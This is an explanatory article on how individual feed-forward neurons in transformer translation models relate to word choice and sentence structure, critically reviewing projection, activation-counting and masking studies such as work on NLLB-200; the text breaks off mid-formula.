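# Neurons for word choice and neurons for sentence structure in transformer translation models

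## What word choice, sentence structure and neurons are in a translation model

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network design, for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Variants of it now underlie most large language models. A transformer that translates has to choose which target-language word to use for a given meaning (lexical choice) and arrange the chosen words into a sentence (syntactic structure). Linguists usually treat these two tasks separately.

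The network does this with thousands of small computing units called neurons, and some researchers think that single neurons specialise in one job or the other. Ruiz Wilson (2024), in *Analysis of Neurons in a Transformer Neural Machine Translation Model*, claims to have found such neurons in the last feed-forward layer of NLLB-200, Meta's multilingual translation model. But Patel, Choshen and Abend (2022), in *On Neurons Invariant to Sentence Structural Changes in Neural Machine Translation*, found no neurons specific to sentence structure in the encoder of an English-German model. Much of the other evidence comes from language models, which continue a text and need not translate, so a result from one kind of model may not hold in the other.

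### From source sentence to output token

In a translation transformer, the encoder turns the source sentence into a series of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The decoder then generates the translation one token at a time, using those vectors and the target tokens it has already produced. Vaswani and colleagues used six layers for the encoder and six for the decoder in their base model. They trained it for English-German on about 4.5 million sentence pairs, with a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens shared by the two languages.

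For each token in the input "She took the book", the model looks up an embedding, which is a learned vector of 512 numbers. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because attention alone doesn't account for word order. The resulting vectors pass through the encoder layers, each of which has an attention part and a feed-forward part.

Attention moves information between positions. The layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each position from that position's current state. It takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of all positions, scales the results, normalises them to sum to one, and uses them as weights to average the value vectors. The vector at "took" can then contain information about "she" and "book". Each attention part of the base model runs eight of these operations, called heads, in parallel.

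A decoder layer has encoder-decoder attention in addition to self-attention. A mask limits the self-attention to the target tokens so far. The encoder-decoder attention takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output, and the source sentence reaches the translation only through this attention. A decoder-only language model has no encoder-decoder attention and processes its prompt and continuation in a single stack of layers.

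Each layer adds what it computes to the vector already at a position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for language models, writes one layer's update as two additions, first the attention output and then the feed-forward output. A layer in a translation decoder makes three. The survey leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that the original translation model applied after every addition, so its description of the vector as a plain running sum is slightly idealised. The description is still useful because it lets an analyst split the final vector into contributions from separate parts of the network.

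At the top of the decoder, the model multiplies the final vector by an output vocabulary matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which the model uses to choose the next token. The model then adds that token to the sentence and repeats the process.

### The feed-forward layer as a sum of neurons

Attention connects positions, and the feed-forward layer does the opposite: it processes every position separately, with the same weights each time. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who studied a language model, write it as follows, leaving out constant bias terms:

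FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the vector of d numbers at one position. K and V are weight matrices with one row for each hidden unit and d columns. The function f is a non-linearity. The original design used the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The hidden layer is wide, with 2,048 units for a vector of 512 numbers in the translation model of Vaswani and colleagues.

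Matrix multiplication is only a compact way to write many small sums, so the same layer can be written out unit by unit:

FFN(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₘ)vₘ

Each term belongs to one feed-forward neuron. The vector kᵢ, a row of K, holds the neuron's input weights, and the vector vᵢ, a row of V, holds its output weights. If x·kᵢ is 3 at some position, the neuron fires with strength 3 and adds three times vᵢ to the residual stream at that position. If x·kᵢ is −0.5, the ReLU returns zero and the neuron adds nothing. The input weights therefore determine when the neuron fires, and the output weights determine what it adds. Because a ReLU activation is never negative, the neuron can add more or less of vᵢ but cannot subtract it.

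Geva and colleagues call kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value, by analogy with a memory that returns stored content when a pattern matches. These are different from the keys and values of attention, which have the same names and letters. In their example, a neuron fires on text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its output weights favour "while" as the next word. Zhang and colleagues note that many recent language models use a gated version of the layer, with an additional weight matrix on the input side. Each neuron then has two sets of input weights, so it is harder to work out from the weights what makes it fire.

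A feed-forward neuron has access to only one position, so it cannot compare a subject with a verb on its own. It can respond to their relation only after attention has brought the relevant information into that position's vector. The behaviour of a neuron that looks syntactic may therefore come from earlier attention heads. A neuron is also rarely active alone. In the 16-layer language model that Geva and colleagues examined, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so hundreds of neurons added to the same vector at once.

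Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard language model. In the original transformer decoder for translation, their share of each layer is closer to half, because each layer has a second attention block with its own weights.

### Two different units called "neuron"

The base model of Vaswani and colleagues has 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each of its twelve layers, 24,576 in all, and a residual stream with 512 coordinates. Researchers use "neuron" for both feed-forward neurons and residual stream coordinates, although they are different objects.

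In *Neuron Specialization*, a study of multilingual translation, Tan, Wu and Monz (2024) use "neuron" to mean a hidden unit of the feed-forward layer. They treat a neuron as active when its value is above zero and inactive when it is zero. Ruiz Wilson's 4,096 neurons in the top layer of NLLB-200 are also feed-forward hidden units. Patel and colleagues instead use the word for residual dimensions, the 1,024 numbers in the vector that leaves each of six encoder layers.

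Findings about feed-forward neurons and residual dimensions need different interpretations. A feed-forward neuron has its own input and output weights, so an analyst can study what activates it and what it contributes. A residual dimension has no such weights and is just one entry in a shared vector. The embedding, the positional code and every earlier layer have all added to that vector, so a high value does not identify the component responsible. A residual dimension also has no natural "off" state, and it can track word identity or sentence position just because that information was in the vector from the start. Even if no single residual dimension tracks the difference between active and passive sentences, a feed-forward neuron might, because its output weights can spread one signal thinly over all the dimensions.

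Neither unit is guaranteed to have a single meaning. Zhang and colleagues describe how networks can represent more properties than they have neurons by encoding them as overlapping directions, so that one neuron fires for several unrelated things. A neuron that responds to passive sentences may also respond to many other things.

### Lexical choice and syntactic structure in one sentence pair

Patel and colleagues illustrate a change of structure with the pair "She took the book" and "The book was taken by her". Natural German translations are these:

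| Voice | English | German | Word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | She took the book | Sie nahm das Buch | she took the book |
| Passive | The book was taken by her | Das Buch wurde von ihr genommen | the book became by her taken |

Lexical choice covers decisions such as translating "took" as "nahm". A translator who understood that she went to fetch the book would write "holte" instead and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. Syntactic structure covers how the words relate to each other: their order, the agreement between subject and verb, and the voice, which is active if the grammatical subject acts and passive if it is acted upon. Both German sentences describe the same event with the same verb and noun but differ in structure.

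The distinction between word choice and sentence structure blurs in the decoder's output. The decoder outputs only tokens, not tree diagrams or labels such as "passive", so it makes every structural decision by choosing the next token. After "Das Buch", the sentence could still be passive or active, because German also allows the active order "Das Buch nahm sie", with the object first. If the model then puts its probability on "wurde", the passive is well under way, and if it puts it on "nahm", the sentence is active. A neuron whose output weights favour "wurde" at that point therefore favours both a word and a structure.

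The passive also needs its own vocabulary. German forms it with "werden", literally "to become", where English uses "to be", according to the University of Michigan's *Active vs Passive Voice*. "Von" introduces the person who acts, and the pronoun after it takes the dative, so "sie" changes to "ihr". The past participle goes to the end of the clause. According to the University of Wisconsin's *Unit 9*, the form "worden" almost always signals a passive in a perfect tense, except in older poetry. If a neuron promotes "worden", that token alone can't show whether the neuron is for the word or for the perfect passive, because the two nearly always occur together.

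Other passive words have the reverse problem, because they serve several constructions. "Werden" also forms the future tense and can be an ordinary verb. Dartmouth's grammar pages give the example "Du wirst erwischt werden" ("You'll get caught"), where "wirst" marks the future and "werden" marks the passive. "Von" also commonly means "of" or "from". A neuron that raises the probability of either word may have nothing to do with voice.

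Agreement also blurs the line between word choice and sentence structure. In a German passive, the verb agrees with the new subject in number and person, as the broadcaster DW explains in its course material, so "das Buch wurde" becomes "die Bücher wurden" in the plural. Grammarians count this as syntax. But a model that has both forms in its vocabulary scores "wurde" and "wurden" as separate tokens, just as it does "nahm" and "holte". The choice between "wurde" and "wurden" depends on the number of the subject, while the choice between "nahm" and "holte" depends on the intended meaning, but the output alone does not show the reason for a choice.

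Finally, the choice of word limits which sentence structures are possible. "Nehmen" has a passive but "bekommen" (to get) does not, so translating "receive" as "bekommen" rules out the ordinary passive. To keep the passive, a model would need another verb, such as "entgegennehmen". Verbs that take a dative object form the passive differently. In Dartmouth's example, "Sie hilft mir" ("She helps me") becomes "Mir wird von ihr geholfen", where "mir" stays dative and does not become the subject. Vossen (2015), in a thesis on the German passive, notes that even many verbs with two participants resist the passive, and that whether some of them allow it depends on the situation. Researchers also have no simple rule for screening out such verbs. *Which verbs do not passivize and why is this*, a corpus study, reports that none of the conditions in the earlier literature holds consistently in German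 texts.

Patel and colleagues found the same dependence when they tried to make their model translate a noun phrase as a clause. One of their English sentences had "after it occurred", which the model kept translating into German with a noun, roughly "after the incident". A native speaker advised them to replace "occurred" with "happened", since otherwise no German clause would work there. The model would therefore have had to change the word before it could change the structure.

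### What a claim about a neuron's role has to show

Because of this overlap, a claim that a neuron handles sentence structure or word choice needs evidence that the neuron responds selectively to that property, affects the output, and has less effect on the other task.

A neuron is selective for a property if it responds to that property more than to others. A neuron that only tracks sentence length can easily seem selective for voice, because the passive "The book was taken by her" has six words and the active "She took the book" has four. Length is then a confound, a property that varies with the one under study and could explain the result instead. Researchers usually guard against confounds with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in only one controlled respect. Real language rarely allows a perfect pair. Changing a sentence from active to passive also adds "was" and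 "by", and Patel and colleagues concede that they do not know what bias the added "by" introduces.

Researchers can also look for selectivity with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a linguistic property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

The claim therefore also needs evidence of an effect on the output, which requires intervention. Ablation sets chosen activations to zero, or to their average value, and measures what the model can no longer do. This tests whether the model needs a unit, but it can miss a unit whose function others duplicate. Steering shifts activations in a chosen direction to test whether the change is enough to alter the output. For example, a researcher can take the average activations on active and on passive sentences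 and move the model's state from one average towards the other. A strong enough shift may alter the output through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own.

A neuron that affects the output may matter for everything, so showing that it has a specific role requires measuring its effect on both word choice and sentence structure. Suppose that removing a set of neurons lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points on agreement and 5 on lexical choice. This difference may not mean that the neurons are specific to agreement, because agreement may just be the more fragile ability, which any damage of that size would harm more. A stronger design is a double dissociation, in which removing set A harms agreement more than lexical choice and removing set B does the reverse. Fragility alone cannot easily produce both results.

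How a neuron is classified depends heavily on the test sentences. Removing a neuron that promotes forms of the German verb "werden" will damage passives but leave most nouns unaffected. A researcher who compared only passives with nouns would call it a syntactic neuron. Active sentences in the future tense would reveal the mistake, because they also need "werden".

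## Reading a neuron's role from its output weights

The easiest way to assign a role to a neuron is output-weight projection, which needs no test sentences. An analyst multiplies the neuron's output weights by the model's output vocabulary matrix to see which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Ruiz Wilson's claim about NLLB-200 relies on this method. It is most direct in the last decoder layer, because no later attention or feed-forward layer can transform what a neuron there adds.

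### From output weights to a list of tokens

Let x be the residual stream at one position just before the last feed-forward layer adds its output. Let gᵢ be the activation of neuron i, vᵢ its output weights, and U the output vocabulary matrix, with one column for each token. Without bias terms and normalisation, the scores for all tokens (the logits) are:

logits = (x + g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₘvₘ)U

Multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, so the scores split into one part for everything before the layer and one part for each neuron:

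logits = xU + g₁(v₁U) + g₂(v₂U) + … + gₘ(vₘU)

The vector vᵢU holds one number for each token in the vocabulary. These projected weights are the same for every sentence, so an analyst can compute them once without running the model. The input affects only gᵢ, which scales the whole vector up or down.

Suppose a neuron has projected weights of +4 for "Haus" and +3 for "Gebäude" (invented numbers). If it fires with strength 0.5, it adds 2.0 to the logit of "Haus" and 1.5 to the logit of "Gebäude". The softmax makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the logit, so the neuron multiplies the odds of "Haus" over "Gebäude" by e^(2.0 − 1.5), or about 1.65. If the two words were equally likely before, the odds are now about 62 to 38. If "Gebäude" was ten times as likely as "Haus", it is still about six times as likely.

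Because only differences between logits matter, the gap between two candidates is more informative about lexical choice than their high rank in the list. If the neuron's weights for most other tokens are near zero, it raises the odds of "Haus" against those tokens by a factor of about 7.4 and the odds of "Gebäude" by about 4.5. Both words would appear at the top of its list, but the neuron mostly promotes the topic of buildings and has a much smaller effect on the choice between the two words.

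Ruiz Wilson's derivation goes straight from the sum to the vocabulary matrix, as the one above does. But an earlier equation in the thesis places a layer normalisation after every part of every layer, including the last. This step subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number α and adds another learned number. With it, neuron i contributes

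(gᵢ/σ) · (α ⊙ (vᵢ − mean(vᵢ)))U

where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Division by σ shrinks or stretches all of a neuron's effects equally, so it preserves the order of the tokens. If σ were 2 in the example and nothing else changed, the factor of 1.65 would fall to 1.28. The α values and the subtraction of the mean can change the order, because they alter the output weights before the projection. A neuron with a large output vector can also raise σ and weaken every other contribution, an effect that no token list displays.

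So the derivation omits a step. An analyst can correct most of the resulting error by centring the output weights and multiplying them by α before the projection, but Ruiz Wilson reports no such correction. The weight sizes and token order in the thesis are therefore approximate. The omission is less likely to explain why a list consists almost entirely of one kind of token.

### A passive neuron that looks lexical

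Suppose a neuron's input weights make it fire only when the decoder is producing a passive, and its largest projected weights, again with invented numbers, are +5 for "wurde", +4 for "worden" and +4 for "von". An analyst who reads only the projected weights may well classify it as a word-choice neuron, because the list contains two forms of one verb and a preposition, and the projection ignores the input weights.

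The three words also belong at different places in the clause. The neuron raises the scores of all three wherever it fires, so other parts of the network must determine which one comes next. Such a neuron could support the passive without influencing word order.

Projection is probably worst at detecting word order. A neuron that delayed participles until the end of a German clause would have its lowest weights on "genommen", "gesehen", "geholfen" and thousands of others, and the twenty lowest would look like an arbitrary set of verbs. Agreement is easier to detect because it has its own tokens. Top tokens such as "wurden", "waren", "haben" and "sind" share plural number but little meaning, which suggests that the neuron has a role in agreement. The analyst would then have to check that it fires after plural subjects.

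### How well the list matches what makes a neuron fire

Geva and colleagues, who proposed the key-value view of feed-forward layers, tested this view for both keys and values in a 16-layer language model. For the keys, they sampled ten neurons per layer and retrieved the 25 passages of training text that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for recurring patterns in the passages and found at least one for every neuron and 3.6 on average, so a single label rarely covers everything that activates a neuron.

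The students labeled each pattern as shallow, such as texts that end in "substitutes", or semantic, such as texts about television shows. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in higher layers. The students had no label for syntax. They would have labeled a neuron that fired on passive clauses as shallow or semantic, so the experiment could not have revealed whether the model had a class of syntactic neurons.

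Geva and colleagues projected each neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary and compared the top token with the word that followed the text that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5 per cent, against 0.0004 per cent for a random token. The projection therefore contains information about a neuron's role, but this strict test failed for more than 96 per cent of neurons. Of the 100 neurons with the most sharply peaked projections, 46 had at least one match among the 50 texts that activated them most. For one neuron in layer 15, the top token "part" followed 92 per cent of those texts, including one that ended in "owing in large".

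Even a correct list predicts little about the output, because many neurons fire at once. Geva and colleagues found that in every layer, for at least 68 per cent of the inputs, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it. A follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), therefore treats feed-forward outputs as updates to the distribution over next tokens.

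Below the last layer, the list can also be unreadable even when the neuron has a clear function. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) describes neurons in the lower layers of a language model that help it solve sums such as 3 + 5. Their output weights project onto sensible tokens only after they are multiplied by the weights of later attention layers. Neurons involved in sentence structure may often work this way. A neuron that marks a subject as plural at the subject's own position can favour "wurden" over "wurde" only through later attention, so a direct projection would not show this connection.

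### What the NLLB-200 thesis found

Ruiz Wilson avoided that difficulty by studying only the top layer of the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200. Each of the layer's 4,096 neurons has a list of tokens from a vocabulary shared by all the model's languages, so Ruiz Wilson needed to know which language each token belongs to in order to summarise the lists. The language identifier that accompanies NLLB performed very poorly on single tokens, so Ruiz Wilson instead counted about 243 million tokens in parallel sentences from 108 languages.

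The first score used Bayes' rule to turn these counts into the probability of language l given token t:

P(l|t) = P(t|l) · P(l) / P(t)

Almost every neuron then seemed to be English, with Turkish and Russian close behind, because English supplied 31 per cent of the tokens, Turkish 24 and Russian 15, while Spanish supplied only 0.7. Ruiz Wilson corrected this by giving every language the same prior probability, 1/108, and rescaling the results to sum to one. For example, if a token makes up 0.02 per cent of all German tokens and 0.01 per cent of all Dutch tokens, and appears in no other language, it should count as two thirds German and one third Dutch, however much text each language has.

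A neuron's association with a language is the sum of these probabilities over the k tokens with the highest projected weights. Ruiz Wilson also computed it for the k tokens with the lowest weights, since a neuron can make output in a language less likely. Ruiz Wilson then ranked the neurons by the entropy of their associations, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is higher when the total is spread more evenly across languages.

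The second score borrows TF-IDF from document search, where it picks out words that are typical of one document. Here each language plays the part of a document. The score multiplies a token's frequency in a language by the logarithm of 108 divided by the number of languages that contain the token. A comma that occurs in all 108 languages scores log 1, which is zero, while a token that occurs in only three gets a large weight. Ruiz Wilson presents four neurons in detail:

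| Neuron | Direction | What its extreme tokens have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-entropy neuron | Promotes | Bantu languages |
| 2949 | Suppresses | Serbian, Bosnian and Macedonian |
| 2088 | Not stated | Both written forms of Norwegian; Slovenian, Croatian, Bosnian, and Serbian in Latin script |
| 2865 | Suppresses | Punctuation, in no particular language |

The Bantu neuron is the clearest example of a neuron associated with a language family, although French scores slightly higher than Lingala, a Bantu language. Ruiz Wilson treats this as noise. For neuron 2949, the probability score ranks English and Bosnian highest, while TF-IDF ranks Serbian and Bosnian highest, with Macedonian third. Ruiz Wilson prefers the TF-IDF ranking because its languages are closely related.

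Script could explain that grouping just as well. Ruiz Wilson notes that Macedonian shares the Cyrillic alphabet with the other two. Russian also uses Cyrillic and is absent from the group, but it lacks some letters that Serbian and Macedonian have, such as љ, њ and џ, and TF-IDF gives more weight to tokens that occur in few languages. A neuron that suppressed these letters would produce the same result without any connection to grammar or vocabulary. A list of the neuron's tokens would show which explanation is right, but Ruiz Wilson prints one only for neuron 2865.

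A shared script explains less about neuron 2088's languages. They all use the Latin alphabet, but so do many languages outside the group. Norwegian and the South Slavic languages happen to share some short words with different meanings, such as "i" ("in" in Norwegian, "and" in Croatian) and "da". Danish has these words too, so if spelling alone explained the group, it would probably include Danish. Another possibility is that the neuron does two unrelated things.

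Neuron 2865 came from the other end of the ranking, with an entropy of 4.52. Ruiz Wilson describes its distribution over languages as very uniform, so the figure is almost certainly in nats (base e), although the formula in the thesis uses base 2. With 108 languages, the maximum entropy is ln 108, or 4.68, in nats and log₂ 108, or 6.75, in bits. An entropy of 4.52 is 97 per cent of the maximum in nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 92 languages, but only 67 per cent in bits, equivalent to about 23 languages. The slip does not affect the ranking, because changing the base multiplies every entropy by the same constant.

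Of the 19 tokens that Ruiz Wilson lists for neuron 2865, 18 are punctuation marks and the other is the letter "e". The question mark has a projected weight of about −11.2, so, ignoring normalisation, an activation of 0.1 would divide its odds relative to an unaffected token by three. This is the closest the thesis comes to sentence structure. Punctuation often marks the end of a clause, and a neuron that fired in the middle of clauses to prevent the model from ending them early would have a structural role. But neuron 2865 could equally fire in the middle of words, where the next token has to be another piece of the same word. The list would be the same in both cases, so only the neuron's activations could distinguish them.

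In the abstract, Ruiz Wilson reports neurons for specific linguistic functions, "from lexical choice to syntactic structure", but the results cover only language groups and punctuation. No experiment compares two words for the same meaning or two structures for the same content. The abstract also mentions neuron activations, but the results come from weights alone. In the conclusion, Ruiz Wilson is more cautious, describing neurons that appear to influence the output language and calling the relation between neurons and linguistic functions "complex and not always clear-cut".

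The scores could hardly have supported the stronger claim, because they reduce every list to a set of languages. A neuron that promoted "Haus" over "Gebäude" and a neuron that promoted "wurde" and "worden" would both be classified as German neurons. A neuron that promoted the passive auxiliary in dozens of languages would have high entropy and land near neuron 2865, where Ruiz Wilson examined one example. The same scores might provide some evidence about structure if they were applied to a single language, with labels for part of speech, number or voice in place of languages.

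The language groups are plausible, and they agree with studies that count which neurons fire for which language, such as Tan and colleagues'. But with two ends for each of 4,096 neurons, Ruiz Wilson had 8,192 lists to choose from, and reports no comparison with random vectors. Tokens of one language may lie close together in the vocabulary matrix, so even a random direction could sometimes raise or lower many of them at once. Ruiz Wilson also did not test whether changing a neuron changes the translations, and leaves boosting neurons for low-resource languages to future work.

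### Neurons that respond to tokens and positions

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), an earlier study co-written by the thesis's co-supervisor Javier Ferrando, shows how a neuron's token list can be misleading. It covers OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Voita and colleagues recorded which feed-forward neurons fired on several million tokens of text, and looked at both the tokens that each neuron's output weights promoted most and those they suppressed most.

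The lower half of the networks contained token detectors, neurons that fire on one to five particular tokens regardless of context. A neuron counted as a token detector if it fired at least 95 per cent of the time that one of its tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Each detector's tokens were mostly variants of a single word, with different capitalisation or endings.

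For over 80 per cent of the detectors, the output weights pointed away from the tokens that triggered them. Voita and colleagues think that these neurons remove the current word from the residual stream to make room for the next one. If "wurde" is at the bottom of a neuron's list, the neuron may therefore oppose the passive, or it may fire after every "wurde" and remove it from the residual stream. In the second case, the neuron is most active in the sentences that its list seems to rule out. Voita and colleagues studied language models and found the detectors in lower layers, so nobody knows whether the top layer of NLLB-200 has any.

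Voita and colleagues also found neurons whose firing depends largely on a token's position and hardly on its content. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons each covered different positions and together covered all of them. They conclude that some neurons do not fit the key-value view, in which every key responds to a pattern in the text.

Position neurons are a confound in research on sentence structure. German main clauses put the participle last, so if all the test sentences are the same length, a neuron that fires from the eighth token onwards would seem to recognise the end of the clause. A researcher could not detect this mistake from the neuron's output weights, and would have to vary sentence length to see whether the neuron responds to the end of the clause or to token position.

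### Weight-based methods from 2026

Most neurons have word lists that mix several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) tries to separate them with a method called ROTATE, which relies on kurtosis, a measure of how far a distribution depends on a few extreme values. The paper first compares neurons that earlier work had tied to a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median single-concept neuron's projection had higher kurtosis than the projections of 90 per cent of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B.

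ROTATE starts from a neuron's weight vector and searches for a direction whose projection has higher kurtosis. A penalty keeps the new direction close to the original vector. When the search converges, the method masks the tokens that stand out in that direction and starts again, up to 50 times. Each direction it finds is called a "vocabulary channel" and affects one small group of tokens. ROTATE needs only the weights, whereas sparse autoencoders learn their directions from large numbers of activations.

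Avrahamy and colleagues tested the method on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. For the input weights, a language model described each channel and wrote texts to match the description. A channel passed if the neuron fired more strongly on these texts than on neutral ones. Between 46 and 71 per cent of the channels passed, compared with 33 to 49 per cent of features from sparse autoencoders and 17 to 25 per cent of random controls. A simpler method, which repeatedly took the top tokens of the plain projection and masked them, did no better than chance on Gemma. This is a reason for caution about reading the first twenty tokens of an unprocessed list, although the test concerned input weights and Ruiz Wilson read output weights.

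The researchers gave the model the output weight vector itself, with a prompt asking it to repeat what it received, and counted the tokens it produced. Removing one channel reduced that channel's tokens by 87 to 90 per cent. Removing a different channel from the same neuron increased those tokens by 14 to 24 per cent on average, with a very wide spread. This is good evidence that the channels are separate parts of the vector, but the test does not measure the neuron's effect on ordinary text.

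ROTATE could help with structure where a few specific words mark a grammatical function. If one neuron promoted "wurde" and "worden" as well as some names of cities, the method should put the two groups into different channels. It could not separate "von" meaning "by" from "von" meaning "from", because they are the same token. It would also tend to miss roles that involve large classes of words. If a direction raises 20 tokens equally in a vocabulary of 200,000 and leaves the rest at zero, its kurtosis is about 10,000. If it raises 20,000 tokens, say all verbs, its kurtosis is only about 5, so the search is unlikely to settle on it. The method takes little enough computing time to try on a translation model. Avrahamy and colleagues needed 3.8 hours on one graphics processor for the 9,216 neurons of a Gemma layer, which has more than twice as many neurons as the top layer of NLLB-200.

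Li, Cao and Liu (2026), in *FFN Lens*, connect the output weights to the input weights. For a token that the model is about to produce, they calculate how much each neuron adds to that token's logit, the term gᵢ(vᵢU). They keep the neurons with the largest contributions, about 40 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, and collect their input weights. Then they extract the part of the residual stream that lies in the space of these input weights and project it onto the vocabulary. The resulting list of tokens describes what these neurons respond to.

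When Llama translated "near" into Spanish "próximo", the list in layer 25 had no obvious connection with either word. In layer 27 it contained "closest", "close", "closer", "nearer" and "nearest", and in layer 31 it consisted of pieces such as "pr" and "Pr". Li and colleagues found the same three stages in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B. Setting the selected neurons to zero changed the model's answer in 32 per cent of cases for the first stage, 62 per cent for the middle stage and 37 per cent for the last. The researchers chose these neurons for their contribution to the answer, so some changes were to be expected, and they report no comparison with equal numbers of random neurons.

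All of this concerns lexical choice in language models. Li and colleagues used only single-word translation and sentences with one word to fill in, so the models never had to order words or make them agree. Their rules for sorting layers would also hide structural signals. They looked up each layer's tokens in WordNet, a database of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and assigned the layer to the first stage if the tokens were missing or had no common meaning. When the model translates "goals" into German in one of their examples, an early layer yields "in", "on", "are" and "is", function words that would deserve a closer look in a study of syntax.

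The procedure would work on whole sentences. After the model has produced "Das Buch", a researcher could look for the neurons that make "wurde" more likely and check what they respond to. It would be better to score each neuron by its contribution to "wurde" minus its contribution to "nahm", because a neuron that raises both equally does not affect the choice between passive and active. If the neurons with the largest difference responded to English "was" and "by" in the source, that would be a first sign of a structural role. The same neurons would also have to make the passive more likely with other verbs, and stay inactive when "wurde" means "became".

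## Counting which neurons fire for which language

Output weights don't reveal when a neuron fires, so researchers have to run the model and record activations. In multilingual translation, most of this work sorts neurons by language, because languages that share a model compete for its capacity. Tan and colleagues found that a shared model translating from English scored an average of 3.7 BLEU points lower than separate two-language models for five languages with plenty of training data, but 8.2 points higher for five languages with little data. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human reference. If different languages relied on different neurons, training could keep them from interfering with one another.

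### Which neurons count as specialised

Tan and colleagues trained a transformer with six encoder layers and six decoder layers, each with 4,096 feed-forward neurons. Their dataset, EC30, has 61 million sentence pairs that link English with 30 languages from five families. They treat every direction as a separate task, so English to German and German to English each get their own set of neurons in every layer.

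To find a set, they run the trained model on validation sentences for that direction. A neuron counts as active for a sentence if its value is above zero at any token, and its frequency aᵢ is the number of sentences for which it is active. They then pick neurons from the most frequent downwards until the set S accounts for 95 per cent of the layer's total:

Σ aᵢ (for i in S) ≥ 0.95 · Σ aᵢ (for all i)

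Suppose a layer has five neurons, which fire in 100, 90, 60, 40 and 10 of 100 sentences. The total is 300, so the set has to reach 285. The first three neurons add up to 250 and the fourth brings the sum to 290, so the set contains the first four neurons.

The word "specialised" overstates how selective such a set is. The rule applies to one translation direction at a time, so a neuron that fires in every sentence of every language belongs to all 60 sets. According to Tan and colleagues, the 95 per cent threshold excludes only about a quarter of the neurons.

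The count also doesn't distinguish a neuron that fires once in a sentence from one that fires at every token. The model receives a language tag at the start of each sentence, so a neuron that responded to the German tag but to no German word or construction would count as active in every German sentence. Tan and colleagues do not mention excluding the tags.

### How the sets overlap

The overlap between two languages is the number of neurons in both of their sets divided by the number in at least one. In the first decoder layer, target languages from the same family overlapped more than those from different families. Arabic and Hebrew overlapped strongly despite their different scripts. Maltese belongs to the same family but also overlapped with the Romance languages, which Tan and colleagues attribute to borrowed vocabulary. A tree they built from the overlaps alone largely reproduced the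 language families.

These figures need a baseline, because large sets overlap by chance. If two random sets each contain a share p of a layer's neurons, their expected overlap is about p/(2 − p). For p = 0.75 that is 0.6, so an overlap of 60 per cent between two languages may be due to chance.

Overlap increased from layer to layer in the encoder and decreased in the decoder. Tan and colleagues conclude that the encoder moves from particular languages towards shared meanings and that the decoder does the reverse. This is plausible, but the sets also grew through the encoder and shrank through the decoder, which could explain part of the trend. If random sets grew from 65 to 85 per cent of a layer, their overlap would rise from 0.48 to 0.74 without any change in what the neurons do. The paper reports no correction for set size. The family pattern is safer because it compares sets within one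 layer.

### Training with the sets

Tan and colleagues then continued training with a mask for each direction. The mask m has a one for every neuron in the set and a zero for every other neuron:

FFN(x) = f(x(m ⊙ K)ᵀ)V

A zero in m wipes out that neuron's input weights and so switches it off. The model uses the same masks when it translates, and all directions still share the rest of the network. The baseline averaged 27.7 BLEU over the 60 directions, and further training changed it as follows:

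| Neurons available to each direction | Change in average BLEU |
|---|---|
| All | +0.1 |
| Random 70 per cent | −0.2 |
| Specialised sets in the encoder only | +1.0 |
| Specialised sets in the decoder only | +1.0 |
| Specialised sets in both | +1.3 |

The comparison with random masks shows that the benefit depends on which neurons the mask keeps. The exact boundary of a set matters less. In a deeper model, masks that removed 70 to 83 per cent of the input weights still gave a gain of 0.6.

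The masks also helped with 870 directions the model never saw in training. For German to Hindi, for example, Tan and colleagues combined the encoder mask for German to English with the decoder mask for English to Hindi. The average score rose by 3.1 BLEU, and the number of directions that scored at least 5 BLEU went from 37 to 381. Scores as low as the baseline's often mean a model is writing in the wrong language. The decoder masks may have helped mainly by preventing this, but the paper does not report how often it happened.

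None of these scores can show whether the masks improved word choice or sentence structure, because better word choice and better word order both raise BLEU.

### An earlier method based on importance

Three years earlier, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, had divided a translation model in a similar way. They measured how much a unit matters to the translation, which frequency does not capture. If hᵢ is the unit's value and L is the model's loss (its error on the training text), the importance for a language pair is the average of

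|hᵢ · ∂L/∂hᵢ|

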